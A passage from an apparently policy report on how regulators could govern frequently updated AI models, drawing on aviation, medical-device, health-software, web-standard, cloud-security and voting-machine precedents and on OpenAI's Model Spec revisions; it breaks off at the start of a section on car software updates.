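It was reasonable for the FAA to delegate some of the work. Most of what it delegated was routine, and its own engineers might have missed the flaw too. But delegation became dangerous when Boeing changed a critical feature after the FAA had formed its view of it, and nobody outside the company reassessed the whole system. AI developers also keep adjusting a model late in development, so an early safety assessment may describe a model quite different from the one they release.

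Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond to critical features before it delegates work on those features. It must also approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with their work. In 2019, the FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It returned part of that power in September 2025, so that Boeing and the FAA issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

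### Why couldn't the FDA approve companies instead of products?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered even broader delegation for medical software. It announced its Pre-Cert pilot in 2017 and chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche. The FDA would assess whether a company reliably produced good software, looking at patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture. An approved company could then release lower-risk products after a shorter review or none, and would share data on how they performed in use.

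The FDA piloted assessing companies, an attractive approach for products that change often because one assessment could cover many releases. But the law required the FDA to judge devices individually, and an agency cannot delegate a judgment that its statute tells it to make. The FDA had to run the pilot within its existing approval routes, which limited the products it could include, and it could not make companies outside the pilot supply the same information. In September 2022, after five years, the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

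New legislation would not remove the deeper problem that a good company can make a bad product. Boeing would probably have scored well on an assessment of its engineering culture in 2015. A company can also deceive its assessors. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone although TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, had approved its quality system. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the law at the time did not require certifiers to make surprise visits or test the implants unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

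Collecting performance data, as Pre-Cert planned, could have caught some bad products after release. For a chatbot, regulators could assess the company and also test a random sample of its updates. The company would keep most of the speed of a company-only assessment, but it wouldn't know which updates would be tested.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. For example, a government might cap the share of users in danger whom a chatbot fails to recognise, and leave the regulators to decide how to test for this. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods. The government would oversee the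 regulators and could withdraw their licences.

Private regulators could pay engineers more than a government can and change their tests overnight. Their obvious weakness is that their customers are the companies they regulate. Credit-rating agencies had a similar weakness before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate securities and many of their top ratings proved badly wrong. Clark also works for a company that would choose its regulator, which is a reason to examine the proposal closely but does not show that it is wrong.

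The government would still have to supervise a private regulator closely enough to deter it from being lenient. Suppose the regulator could earn an extra $3 million a year by going easy on its customers, and would lose a licence worth $50 million if the government caught it. (Both figures are invented.) Going easy is profitable unless the chance of being caught in a given year is above 6%, since 6% of $50 million is $3 million. The government therefore needs enough AI experts to recognise a poor test, though fewer than it would need to test every model itself.

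Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled private regulation mathematically. They warn governments against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because AI companies would adapt to how hard their regulator was looking. They recommend paying regulators routinely and withholding payment from those that miss something they should have found.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, drew on similar ideas. An early version let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could revoke a licence if the body lost its independence from the industry or if its methods became obsolete. The second ground is particularly useful for AI, because a test can become worthless without anyone behaving badly. The protection from lawsuits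 is harder to defend, because although it would encourage developers to seek certification, it might make it harder for people injured by a wrongly certified model to get compensation.

A federal version would also have to satisfy the Supreme Court. In 2025 the court upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme that a private company helped to run, because a public agency kept the final say. A private AI regulator would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if a public agency approved its rules and could overrule its decisions.

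### What keeps delegated power accountable?

A mandate is narrow enough when outsiders can tell whether the body has exceeded it. If an assembly had set a limit of 20 needless alerts for each additional person found to be in danger, anyone with the test results could check whether a specialist body had kept to it. It would be much harder to show that the body had broken an instruction to "keep users safe".

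An agency should publish its reasons even when it decides not to act. If the Commission had to explain each year why it was keeping the compute threshold, researchers could challenge its evidence and Parliament could question its priorities. American agencies now have a further incentive to explain their decisions, because judges no longer defer to their reasoning but can still be persuaded by it when it is good. In an emergency, an agency can explain a measure after adopting it, as long as the measure lapses if no explanation follows.

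Independent expertise is harder to get, because many of the people who best understand the latest models work for the companies that make them. The Code's experts pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited from leading developers by offering unusually high pay and hiring quickly. Former employees may still have friends at their old companies or own shares in them, so they should declare these interests and stay out of decisions about those companies. A regulator that refused to hire them would probably depend even more on what the companies chose to tell it.

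The power to revoke is credible only if somebody else can do the work. The FAA could stop Boeing from issuing certificates because its own inspectors could issue them instead. If one private laboratory ran every safety test for chatbots and the government withdrew that laboratory's licence, the government would have to halt all releases or let them go ahead untested. The government could avoid that choice by licensing at least two laboratories and keeping a small testing team of its own.

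## Can a rule point to a specification that keeps changing?

Regulators and testing laboratories often keep detailed requirements in a separate document that companies must follow by law. Suppose a statute requires chatbot developers to meet a safety specification that specialists revise several times a year. With a static reference, the statute names one edition, and later editions have no legal force until somebody amends the law. With a dynamic reference, developers must follow whichever edition is current.

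### Old editions and unelected editors

American federal agencies have to use static references. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), an agency that incorporates an outside publication into a rule adopts only the approved edition, not future revisions. The rule must state the publication's date and edition, according to the eCFR, the code's online version. To adopt a newer edition, the agency must publish a notice of the change.

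The EU treats harmonised standards similarly. The Commission cites a particular edition in the Official Journal, and a revised edition gives companies the presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites it too. Comments that CEN and CENELEC defer to a second edition under the October 2025 shortcuts therefore have no legal effect until the Commission cites that edition.

Static references can become very old. The American workplace rule on forklift trucks relied on a design standard from 1969, and the safety agency did not propose adding newer editions until 2022. AI documents go out of date much faster. Suppose that on 12 September 2025 an agency had started work on a rule that named that day's edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. If the work had taken the Cato Institute's median of 401 days, the final rule would have appeared on 18 October 2026. By then OpenAI had announced three newer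 editions, and it published a fourth 11 days later.

A dynamic reference avoids this delay but gives the document's editors power over the law. In 1996 Pennsylvania's legislature told doctors to rate injured workers using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. Workers with a rating below 50% could have their benefits limited to another 500 weeks. The statute did not restrict how or how often the association could change the guide, and it issued two new editions over the next 12 years. In 2017 the state's supreme court struck the provision down because the legislature had handed over its lawmaking power. A year later, legislators replaced it with a static reference to a printing from April 2009.

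The conflict would be sharper if a company had to obey a specification that it also edited. If a statute required OpenAI to follow the current Model Spec, the company could change its own legal duties by updating a web page.

### Newer editions for health-record software

The US health department reached a compromise for software that stores patients' records. Its health technology office, ONC, runs a certification programme for this software, and hospitals that do not use certified products can receive lower Medicare payments. The certification rules name particular editions of data standards. *Aligning with Standards Development Community* (Shanbhag and Smith) describes how a 2020 rule created the Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP), which lets developers use newer editions that the head of ONC has approved, while the older edition stays in the regulation.

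ONC does this once a year. It invites public comments on newer editions, announces its choices in June and lets developers use them after 60 days, according to ONC's *2026 Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP) Fact Sheet* (2026). After the first few rounds, ONC moved the timetable to fit the standards bodies' publishing cycle.

One of the standards, USCDI, lists the health data that certified systems must be able to exchange, such as allergies and test results. Developers could start using version 5 on 29 August 2025, according to ASTP/ONC's *Advancements in Health IT* (2025). ONC's *Advancements in Health IT* (2026) announced the approval of version 6, along with newer standards for asking insurers to authorise treatment in advance. The regulation itself specifies version 3, so developers can use a version three editions newer than the one in the regulation.

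Version 6 became available for certified products about 13 months after ONC published it, while version 3 became compulsory about three and a half years after publication. This comparison favors SVAP because permitting an edition is easier than requiring it. At the seven-week pace used earlier, there would be about eight AI releases in 13 months, so an AI regulator would have to run the process several times a year.

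A developer that uses SVAP must notify its customers and the body that certified its product, and show that the product conforms to the new edition. ONC's public list of certified products records which newer editions each product uses, so a hospital can look up the edition that applies to its software, which a chatbot user generally cannot do.

Because SVAP is voluntary, an approved edition may have few users. A hospital gains little from a new data format until other hospitals can read it. If a new edition added a demanding test for sycophancy, an AI developer whose model would fail it could stay with the old edition. SVAP suits improvements that companies want to adopt, but a safety regulator would also need to set a date after which the old edition no longer counts.

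Frequent editions also create work for testers. The *SVAP Update Guide* explains how to build new and updated tests each year for a single certification requirement that depends on three specifications. An AI safety test would probably take longer to update, because testers would have to check that the test measured the right behaviour as well as that the software ran.

SVAP is part of a wider requirement that developers test certified products where people use them. ONC's main page for the programme, *Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP)*, states that developers have not had to report most results of this testing since June 2025. ONC therefore receives less evidence about how well products work in practice, including those that have moved to a newer edition. ONC also relaxed enforcement of USCDI version 3 to comply with a presidential order on sex and gender. The regulation still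 named the same edition, but developers' duties changed in practice. An edition number is therefore a reliable guide to those duties only if the regulator also records what it has stopped enforcing.

ONC comes close to a dynamic reference for the standard codes that certified software uses for diseases, drugs and laboratory tests. Developers can already use newer versions of these code lists unless the health secretary prohibits them, so ONC's *Standards Version Advancement Process*, the page that lists editions for public comment, leaves these lists out. This is sensible, since a new drug needs a code promptly and adding one rarely changes anyone's rights. An AI specification could treat new examples of a known danger the same way.

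### The web's living standard

Web browsers follow a specification that has no final edition. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published version 4.01 of HTML, the language of web pages, in 1999, then concentrated on a stricter successor that browser makers did not want. In 2004 people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up a rival group, WHATWG, to keep developing HTML. WHATWG dropped version numbers in 2011 and has since maintained HTML as a "living standard" that its editors can change on any day.

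W3C continued to publish numbered editions. It finished HTML5 in 2014, almost 15 years after version 4.01, and issued two more by the end of 2017. The two groups' texts differed in places, so web developers could not always tell which to follow. In 2019 the groups agreed to work on one living text, and W3C stopped writing its own.

WHATWG still keeps a dated snapshot of the text after every change and publishes a "review draft" about every six months. Companies need a fixed text when they promise not to enforce their patents against people who implement the standard, because they cannot sensibly make that promise about text that hasn't been written yet.

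All the main browsers build on the living standard, partly because their makers control it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla form WHATWG's steering group. A significant change normally needs support from at least two browser makers and tests that show whether a browser has implemented it. These requirements keep the standard close to what browsers do. Website owners can comment but do not have the same power to stop a change.

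In July 2021 Google's Chrome began blocking certain pop-up messages from content embedded in another site, a change that other browser makers supported. The change broke some teaching websites that ran students' code in embedded windows, and Google suspended it within weeks. The discussion before the release had been public, but it had not reached the people who would notice the problem, so the complaints came afterward.

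HTML's editors can usually avoid such trouble because they try hard not to break existing pages. A page from 1999 still opens in a modern browser. An AI safety specification's editors could not always promise that existing models would still comply, since they might need to forbid something that one of those models does.

Lawmakers still tend to choose a specific edition when they make a web standard binding. In April 2024 the US Justice Department required state and local governments to make their websites accessible to disabled people by following version 2.1 of a W3C guideline, published in 2018. Version 2.2 had been available for six months by then. The department partly avoided tying governments to the older version by allowing other methods that give equal or better access, so a government could use version 2.2 without waiting for another rule.

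### OpenAI's editions of the Model Spec

AI developers' own behaviour documents are also specifications that keep changing, although no law requires models to follow them. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. With the second edition, it placed the text in the public domain and said that not every later update would get a blog post (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI keeps an archive of the released versions from the second edition onwards, and its *Model Release Notes* summarise several later updates.

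| Edition | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Major rewrite, with more emphasis on intellectual freedom |
| 12 September 2025 | Rules for agents, a separate top level of authority and changes from a public survey |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on chatbots |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | More guidance on teenagers and false premises; outdated advice removed |
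| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; most style guidance retired |

The five editions from September 2025 onwards came out about 15 weeks apart on average, with gaps ranging from six weeks to eight months. Some revisions were clearly necessary. The August 2026 edition, for example, removed advice written for models that could not yet reason through a problem before answering. A statute that had copied the old text would have kept that advice in force after newer models no longer needed it.

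The October 2026 edition shows why outsiders need an exact list of changes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained the reorganisation as a way to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the edition also "expanded guidance on controlling and communicating side effects". That guidance dates from September 2025 and tells agents to avoid irreversible actions where possible and to disclose them.

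The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found another change to the same principle. His *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a changelog entry that made it "a user-level principle", which a user can explicitly set aside. It had previously been at the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation. Readers of the news summary would have learned that the guidance had grown but not that users could now set it aside.

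The practical effect may be small. Mowshowitz relays an AI model's opinion that users could already authorise much the same behaviour. The new edition also adds a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation. But side effects often fall on people outside the conversation, such as the owner of a website that an agent damages, and a user is not well placed to waive protection for them. The quoted entry gives no reason for the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI considered this problem.

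OpenAI consults its staff before it publishes an edition and the public mostly afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. Public surveys and feedback have led to some revisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that when the company published the October edition, it asked people where they disagreed with it. American agencies similarly ask for comments when they publish interim final rules, but they normally promise to reply.

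### Which edition governed which model?

OpenAI's release notes list new models and new editions of the Model Spec on the same page but do not state which edition applied to which model. Comparing dates does not settle the question, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training can fall behind the Spec. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, the latest edition in the notes was almost seven months old, and the next appeared 40 days later. The model could have reflected either edition, or parts of both.

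Sometimes the model changes before the specification does. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of mental distress more accurately. It published expanded guidance on delusions and mania in the Model Spec 24 days later. The company may have drafted the guidance before it trained the model, but the public had no chance to comment on the wording before OpenAI released the update.

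The missing link also makes it harder to measure progress. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. An AI grader scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a median score of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. But the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, so GPT-4o may have lost marks for breaking rules that did not exist when it launched. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge this but think most of their evidence still points to real improvement.

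A fairer comparison would grade each model twice, once against the edition that applied at its release and once against the current one. The first score would show whether the company kept to its stated intentions, and the second whether the model meets today's expectations. OpenAI's archive contains most of the editions needed, but somebody still has to say which one applied to each model. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also received the highest score, so an outside check would be useful. The published prompts do not yet cover agents, so outsiders have no way to test the guidance on side effects.

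Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one reason was that Claude struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations. Anthropic rewrote the whole document, so a line-by-line comparison would show little except that almost everything had changed. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains the new approach in general terms, but readers who want to know what happened to a particular old principle have to search for it themselves.

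The constitution is clearly dated and important in training, but it is only loosely tied to individual models. Lawfare notes that Anthropic intends it for current and future versions of Claude. *Claude's Constitution* calls itself the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, but it covers only general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic promises to report differences between Claude's behaviour and the constitution in places such as its system cards. Those cards describe particular models, so they would also be a natural place to name the edition of the constitution.

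Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as the documents say they should. These warnings are honest, but they make the documents harder to enforce. The FTC can pursue a company for breaking a specific promise to consumers, but it has a much weaker basis for acting on a statement of what the company hopes its model will do.

### Editions that outsiders could check

A legislature could use a static reference for the few rules that need the most public consent and a controlled dynamic reference for the rest. The statute would name one edition of a short set of core rules, which only an assembly or the legislature could change. Developers would also have to follow the current edition of the detailed rules, as long as a specialist body had revised them by a set procedure. In the United States, Congress would probably have to authorise this.

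The time for comments should depend on how much a change could affect people. The periods below are illustrative.

| Change | Example | Time for comments | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Repairing an example that contradicts its rule | None | The editor |
| New test or example under an existing rule | Adding a newly recognised sign of delusion | Two weeks | The specialist body |
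| Changed default or level of authority | Letting users switch off limits on side effects | 60 days | The specialist body, with written replies to comments |
| Changed core | Letting a chatbot alert relatives without permission | About ten weeks, with meetings of a standing panel | An assembly or the legislature |

Edition numbers can show readers what kind of change to expect. Programmers often number software in three parts, such as 4.2.1, and raise the first number when a change could stop older programs working. In a specification, the first number could rise for a new core, the second for a changed default, and the third for tests and corrections. A developer would then know that an update from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2 left its main duties the same.

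The 60-day period is longer than the assumed seven weeks between relevant releases, so the specialist body would need a faster procedure for emergencies. It could publish an urgent edition that took effect immediately and lapsed after 90 days unless the body had answered comments on it. ESMA's restrictions on short selling lapse in a similar way.

Editors would be tempted to label a change as smaller than it is. OpenAI described part of its October revision as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that principles such as "love humanity", which used to have its own section, are about more than style. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but it chose both the change and the label. Under a public scheme, a few outside reviewers could be allowed to move a disputed change up to the 60-day procedure. They should not be able to delay it further, because a competitor could then use the objection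 to block a rule it disliked.

The core also needs its own definitions. Suppose an assembly had allowed chatbots to alert relatives only when a user's life was in danger. If the specialist body could redefine "danger" to include ordinary sadness, it could broaden that permission without changing the assembly's rule. OpenAI's root level does not protect against this, because it restricts users and developers but OpenAI can still rewrite it.

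Each edition should come with a complete list of changes and a reason for every one that affects behaviour. The EU's Code of Practice already asks signatories to record how and why they change their safety frameworks. The reason could often be a single sentence. If OpenAI had written that it moved the side-effects principle because users needed agents to complete certain tasks, critics could have asked for examples or suggested a narrower exception.

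Developers would have to state which edition applied to each release, including unannounced updates. They might object that training draws on many internal documents and cannot follow one edition exactly. A developer could instead name the edition it tested the model against and list any rules the model did not yet meet. If it later changed the model, it would repeat the relevant tests and update the statement. This would cost much less than retraining the model for every new edition, and an outside tester could check the statement.

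### Can readers follow frequent revisions?

A charity with one AI specialist may struggle to follow even a well-run series of editions. Mowshowitz, who regularly writes about AI, worked from a specially made comparison of the two Model Specs and still called the resulting article "highly 'optional'" for most readers. If following the rules takes that much effort, companies with large legal teams will have more influence over them.

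Lists of changes greatly reduce the reading. Suppose a specification takes six hours to read and its list of changes takes half an hour. If ten developers each publish four editions a year, reading every edition takes 240 hours, while reading the lists takes 20. If they shared one specification with four editions a year, reading its lists would take two hours. This is a good argument for one public document covering the rules that all developers should follow, with separate company documents for matters such as tone.

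The saving depends on keeping the lists clear. OpenAI's October edition moved sections, changed the model's name from "the assistant" to "GPT", removed style guidance and altered a principle's level of authority, all at once. An automatic comparison of the two texts marks hundreds of harmless edits alongside the few that matter. Programmers often avoid this problem by moving code in one step and changing what it does in another. OpenAI could have published one edition that only reorganised the text and a second with the new rules. Readers would have had to follow two editions, but would have found the important changes more easily.

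Most people will never read any edition, and a workable scheme should not expect them to. A parent may only want to know whether a chatbot can contact the family in an emergency, so the core should be short and change rarely. Companies that build products on a model need notice before a default changes, like the 60 days ONC gives health-software developers. Researchers and campaigners need the full record, and regulators could pay some of them to examine it for groups without a specialist.

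Small revisions can still add up to a large one. Ten separate additions to the list of danger signs might each seem reasonable but together make a chatbot report far more people than an assembly expected. Once a year, a standing panel should therefore compare the current edition directly with the last one it approved. If the rules no longer do what the panel agreed to, it could reopen the core even if no edition that year had changed it.

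## Which software updates should need fresh approval?

Even when a specification is settled, someone has to decide which model updates must pass a fresh check against it. Regulators of medical devices, cloud services, voting machines and cars have faced this question for longer, because companies also change the software in those products after regulators accept it.

A regulator can require approval before every change. It can instead approve a class of changes once and let the manufacturer make them without asking again, or it can require only notice, before or after the change.

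Reviewing every update catches the most faults but delays harmless updates too. As an invented example, suppose a developer makes 50 updates a year, two of them seriously faulty, and each review takes four weeks and has a 75% chance of catching a faulty update. Reviewing all 50 catches 1.5 faulty updates a year on average and causes 200 weeks of delay in total. If the regulator reviews only the ten that look riskiest, and those ten include 80% of the faulty ones, reviewers catch 1.2 a year on average and the total delay falls to 40 weeks.

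The saving depends on spotting the risky updates beforehand. If the ten updates for review were picked at random, they would include only 20% of the faulty ones, and reviewers would catch 0.3 of them a year. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so a sorting rule based on the developer's expectations would probably have let it through without review.

### Change control plans for medical devices

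In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" (PCCP) together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what a plan for AI software should contain.

The first part describes the modifications. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on new data or make it work with images from another brand of scanner. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan also states how often the software will be updated, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

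The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the software, measure its performance and release the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance, so the manufacturer cannot choose an easier one after seeing the results. The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

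A plan cannot change what the device is for, so software approved to detect scarred lungs could not become a cancer detector under one. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer probably needs a new submission to release it. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. Changing the plan itself usually requires another submission too.

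The law also limits gradual drift. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The FDA has to review a modified version in a later submission before manufacturers can use it for comparison.

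### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. The original version used only CT scans. The manufacturer, IMVARIA, then added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When that information is missing, the software uses the original version.

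*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA. The protocol required the update to meet the original device's targets, which were to identify more than 30% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly rule out more than 80% of people without it (specificity). The update also had to be "non-inferior", meaning the data had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more on either measure.

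| Measure | Original version | Updated version | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed because the lower end of each interval is well above −10, but both intervals include zero, so the study does not show that the new version is better. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them, which could be luck. On the detailed scans that the device is meant for, the new version found one more patient with the disease and correctly ruled out two more without it. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

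This is a small gain, but the plan also spared the manufacturer a new submission. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that in 2024 the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear AI devices similar to existing ones and 372 days to authorise new kinds. At the pace assumed earlier, one AI release every seven weeks, there would be about three releases in 151 days and about eight in 372.

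The ten-point margin could let an update miss about eight more of the 83 patients. If a manufacturer compared each update only with the one before, four updates that each lost three points could all pass while the device lost 12 points overall. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by setting fixed targets and comparing the update with the version the FDA authorised, though its 30% sensitivity target is far below what the original achieved.

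Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair. But a manufacturer that tried dozens of candidate updates on those 300 patients would eventually find one that did well on them by chance. A plan for frequent updates therefore needs new test cases, which are expensive when confirming each diagnosis may require surgery.

### How many AI devices have a plan?

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised change control plan. Almarie and colleagues found a higher rate for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had one.

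The different periods explain only part of this gap. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, counted 22 plans in 2025 for radiology alone. Together with the 28 from 2024, that makes 50, already more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found for 2023 through 2025.

The researchers must therefore have counted differently. Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases to find authorised plans, while Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's summary of each device and recorded whether it mentioned a plan. This difference could matter a lot, because the radiology preprint found that the FDA's public database and its summaries disagreed for nine of the 34 devices with plans. The true share for these years is probably between 5% and 17%, which would mean that more than four in five devices had no plan.

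Outsiders often cannot see what a plan permits. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the 43 plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be told. In radiology, the public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or state what drop in accuracy would trigger retraining.

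### Why do so few manufacturers use them?

Dabek and colleagues concluded that manufacturers with different levels of experience could obtain a plan, so they attributed the low numbers to "unidentified barriers". Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to manage a changing model under the FDA's new expectations. Plans are also recent, since the final guidance came out only in December 2024 and most of the radiology plans followed it.

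A manufacturer also has to write the plan before it sells any devices, but gains only if it later makes one of the listed changes. To use invented figures, if a plan adds $300,000 to the first submission and would save a $500,000 submission later, it is worth writing only if the chance of making a listed change is above 60%. If the plan has unresolved problems, the FDA may authorise the device without it, so a manufacturer in a hurry can drop the plan. Small changes that never needed a submission give no reason to write a plan.

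Manufacturers must also predict their own updates. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) observe in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that developers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee a change when they submit, and that how flexible a plan is depends in practice on what the regulator will accept. One of these authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but the first point would be hard to dispute.

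Without a plan, many manufacturers leave the model unchanged. It can then become less accurate as a hospital's patients and scanners change. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. A regulator that makes updates expensive may therefore keep an ageing model in use without learning that it has got worse.

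The imaging company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology software from product review if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar product and monitored its devices after sale. The company made the request in October 2025 and the FDA refused it on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026). The RSNA, a radiologists' society, had objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as updates.

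The FDA had good evidence for refusing. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that over several years the agency had paused every application for one type of this software, each time partly because of problems with the manufacturer's performance testing or its results. Many of the manufacturers already had a cleared product. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice a faulty update, since a doctor often can't tell a correct cancer warning from a false one without a biopsy. It pointed manufacturers to change control plans instead.

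### FedRAMP's move from permission to notice

FedRAMP is the US government programme that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Providers used to need permission for significant changes. In April 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* called this process "a devastating bottleneck" and proposed replacing it. Some companies had been running separate versions of their products for the government, which they updated more slowly, and one agency could block an improvement that others wanted.

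FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could switch to notifying agencies. The full rules, published on 24 June in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), divide changes into four classes.

| Class of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular security patches and ordinary improvements | Nothing beyond keeping records |
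| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing government data to a new service | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on government data | Give notice 30 business days before starting and again 10 business days before, then within five business days of finishing and of completing the checks |
| Certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Obtain a new assessment |

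In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change immediately and send the notices afterwards. The provider decides which class a change belongs to, but must record its reasoning and show it to FedRAMP on request. FedRAMP can require a provider with a corrective action plan to go back to seeking approval for changes.

The final rules are looser than the draft. In the draft, an independent assessor had to agree before any transformative change. The final version only recommends an outside review, and only where the decision needs human judgement. The draft also encouraged providers to leave agencies out of transformative changes unless they opted in, but the final rules don't. An agency that dislikes a change may have 30 business days' warning but no way to keep the old version, so the warning gives it little power unless it can move to another service.

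FedRAMP wanted most providers on its established certification route to adopt the new process by the end of 2026. The full rules have been available since July and do not bind existing providers until January 2027, so it is too early to judge them by their results. The most useful evidence would be how often providers classify a change too low and whether security incidents become more common.

The notice periods would work badly for AI models. Thirty business days is six weeks, almost the whole interval between relevant releases at the assumed pace. The later notices can arrive after an update has already been withdrawn. If OpenAI had treated the April 2025 GPT-4o update as an adaptive change, it would have had until 9 May to notify customers, ten days after it finished withdrawing the new version. It would not have had to notify them if it had treated the update as an ordinary improvement.

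### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems, and many states will not use a system without its approval. The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test the whole system, and must get further testing when it modifies the software. The commission adopted version 2.0 of its guidelines in February 2021 but did not certify a system under them until July 2025.

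Slow certification can leave known problems in place. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 7 in January 2020, ten months before a presidential election, while many certified election systems still ran on it. Microsoft offered free security updates for these systems, but installing one changes a certified product. In November 2019, the commission had extended its shortcut for minor hardware changes to cover minor software changes too. Once a laboratory confirms that a change will not materially affect how the system works, the commission can approve the change without a full round of tests.

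Even a certified update may take years to reach voters. In June 2022, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed several vulnerabilities in a Dominion touchscreen voting machine, though it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. The commission certified a newer version of Dominion's system in March 2023. Georgia, which used the machines statewide, decided to wait until after the November 2024 election to install it because updating tens of thousands of pieces of equipment would be a huge job. Certification accounted for nine months of the delay, and Georgia's decision accounted for the other 20.

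Officials have good reasons to be slow to approve software updates for voting machines. The losing side has to accept the result, and a last-minute software change would give it grounds for doubt. Elections happen on known dates, so officials can freeze the software beforehand and update it between elections. If the machine produces a paper ballot that the voter can check, officials can recount the votes without trusting the software. People use chatbots every day, so there is no quiet period for updates, and there is usually nothing like a paper ballot to check a chatbot's answers against.

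### Car software under UN Regulation 156

Cars also receive software updates, often over a mobile connection. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, sets rules for these updates. The EU has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

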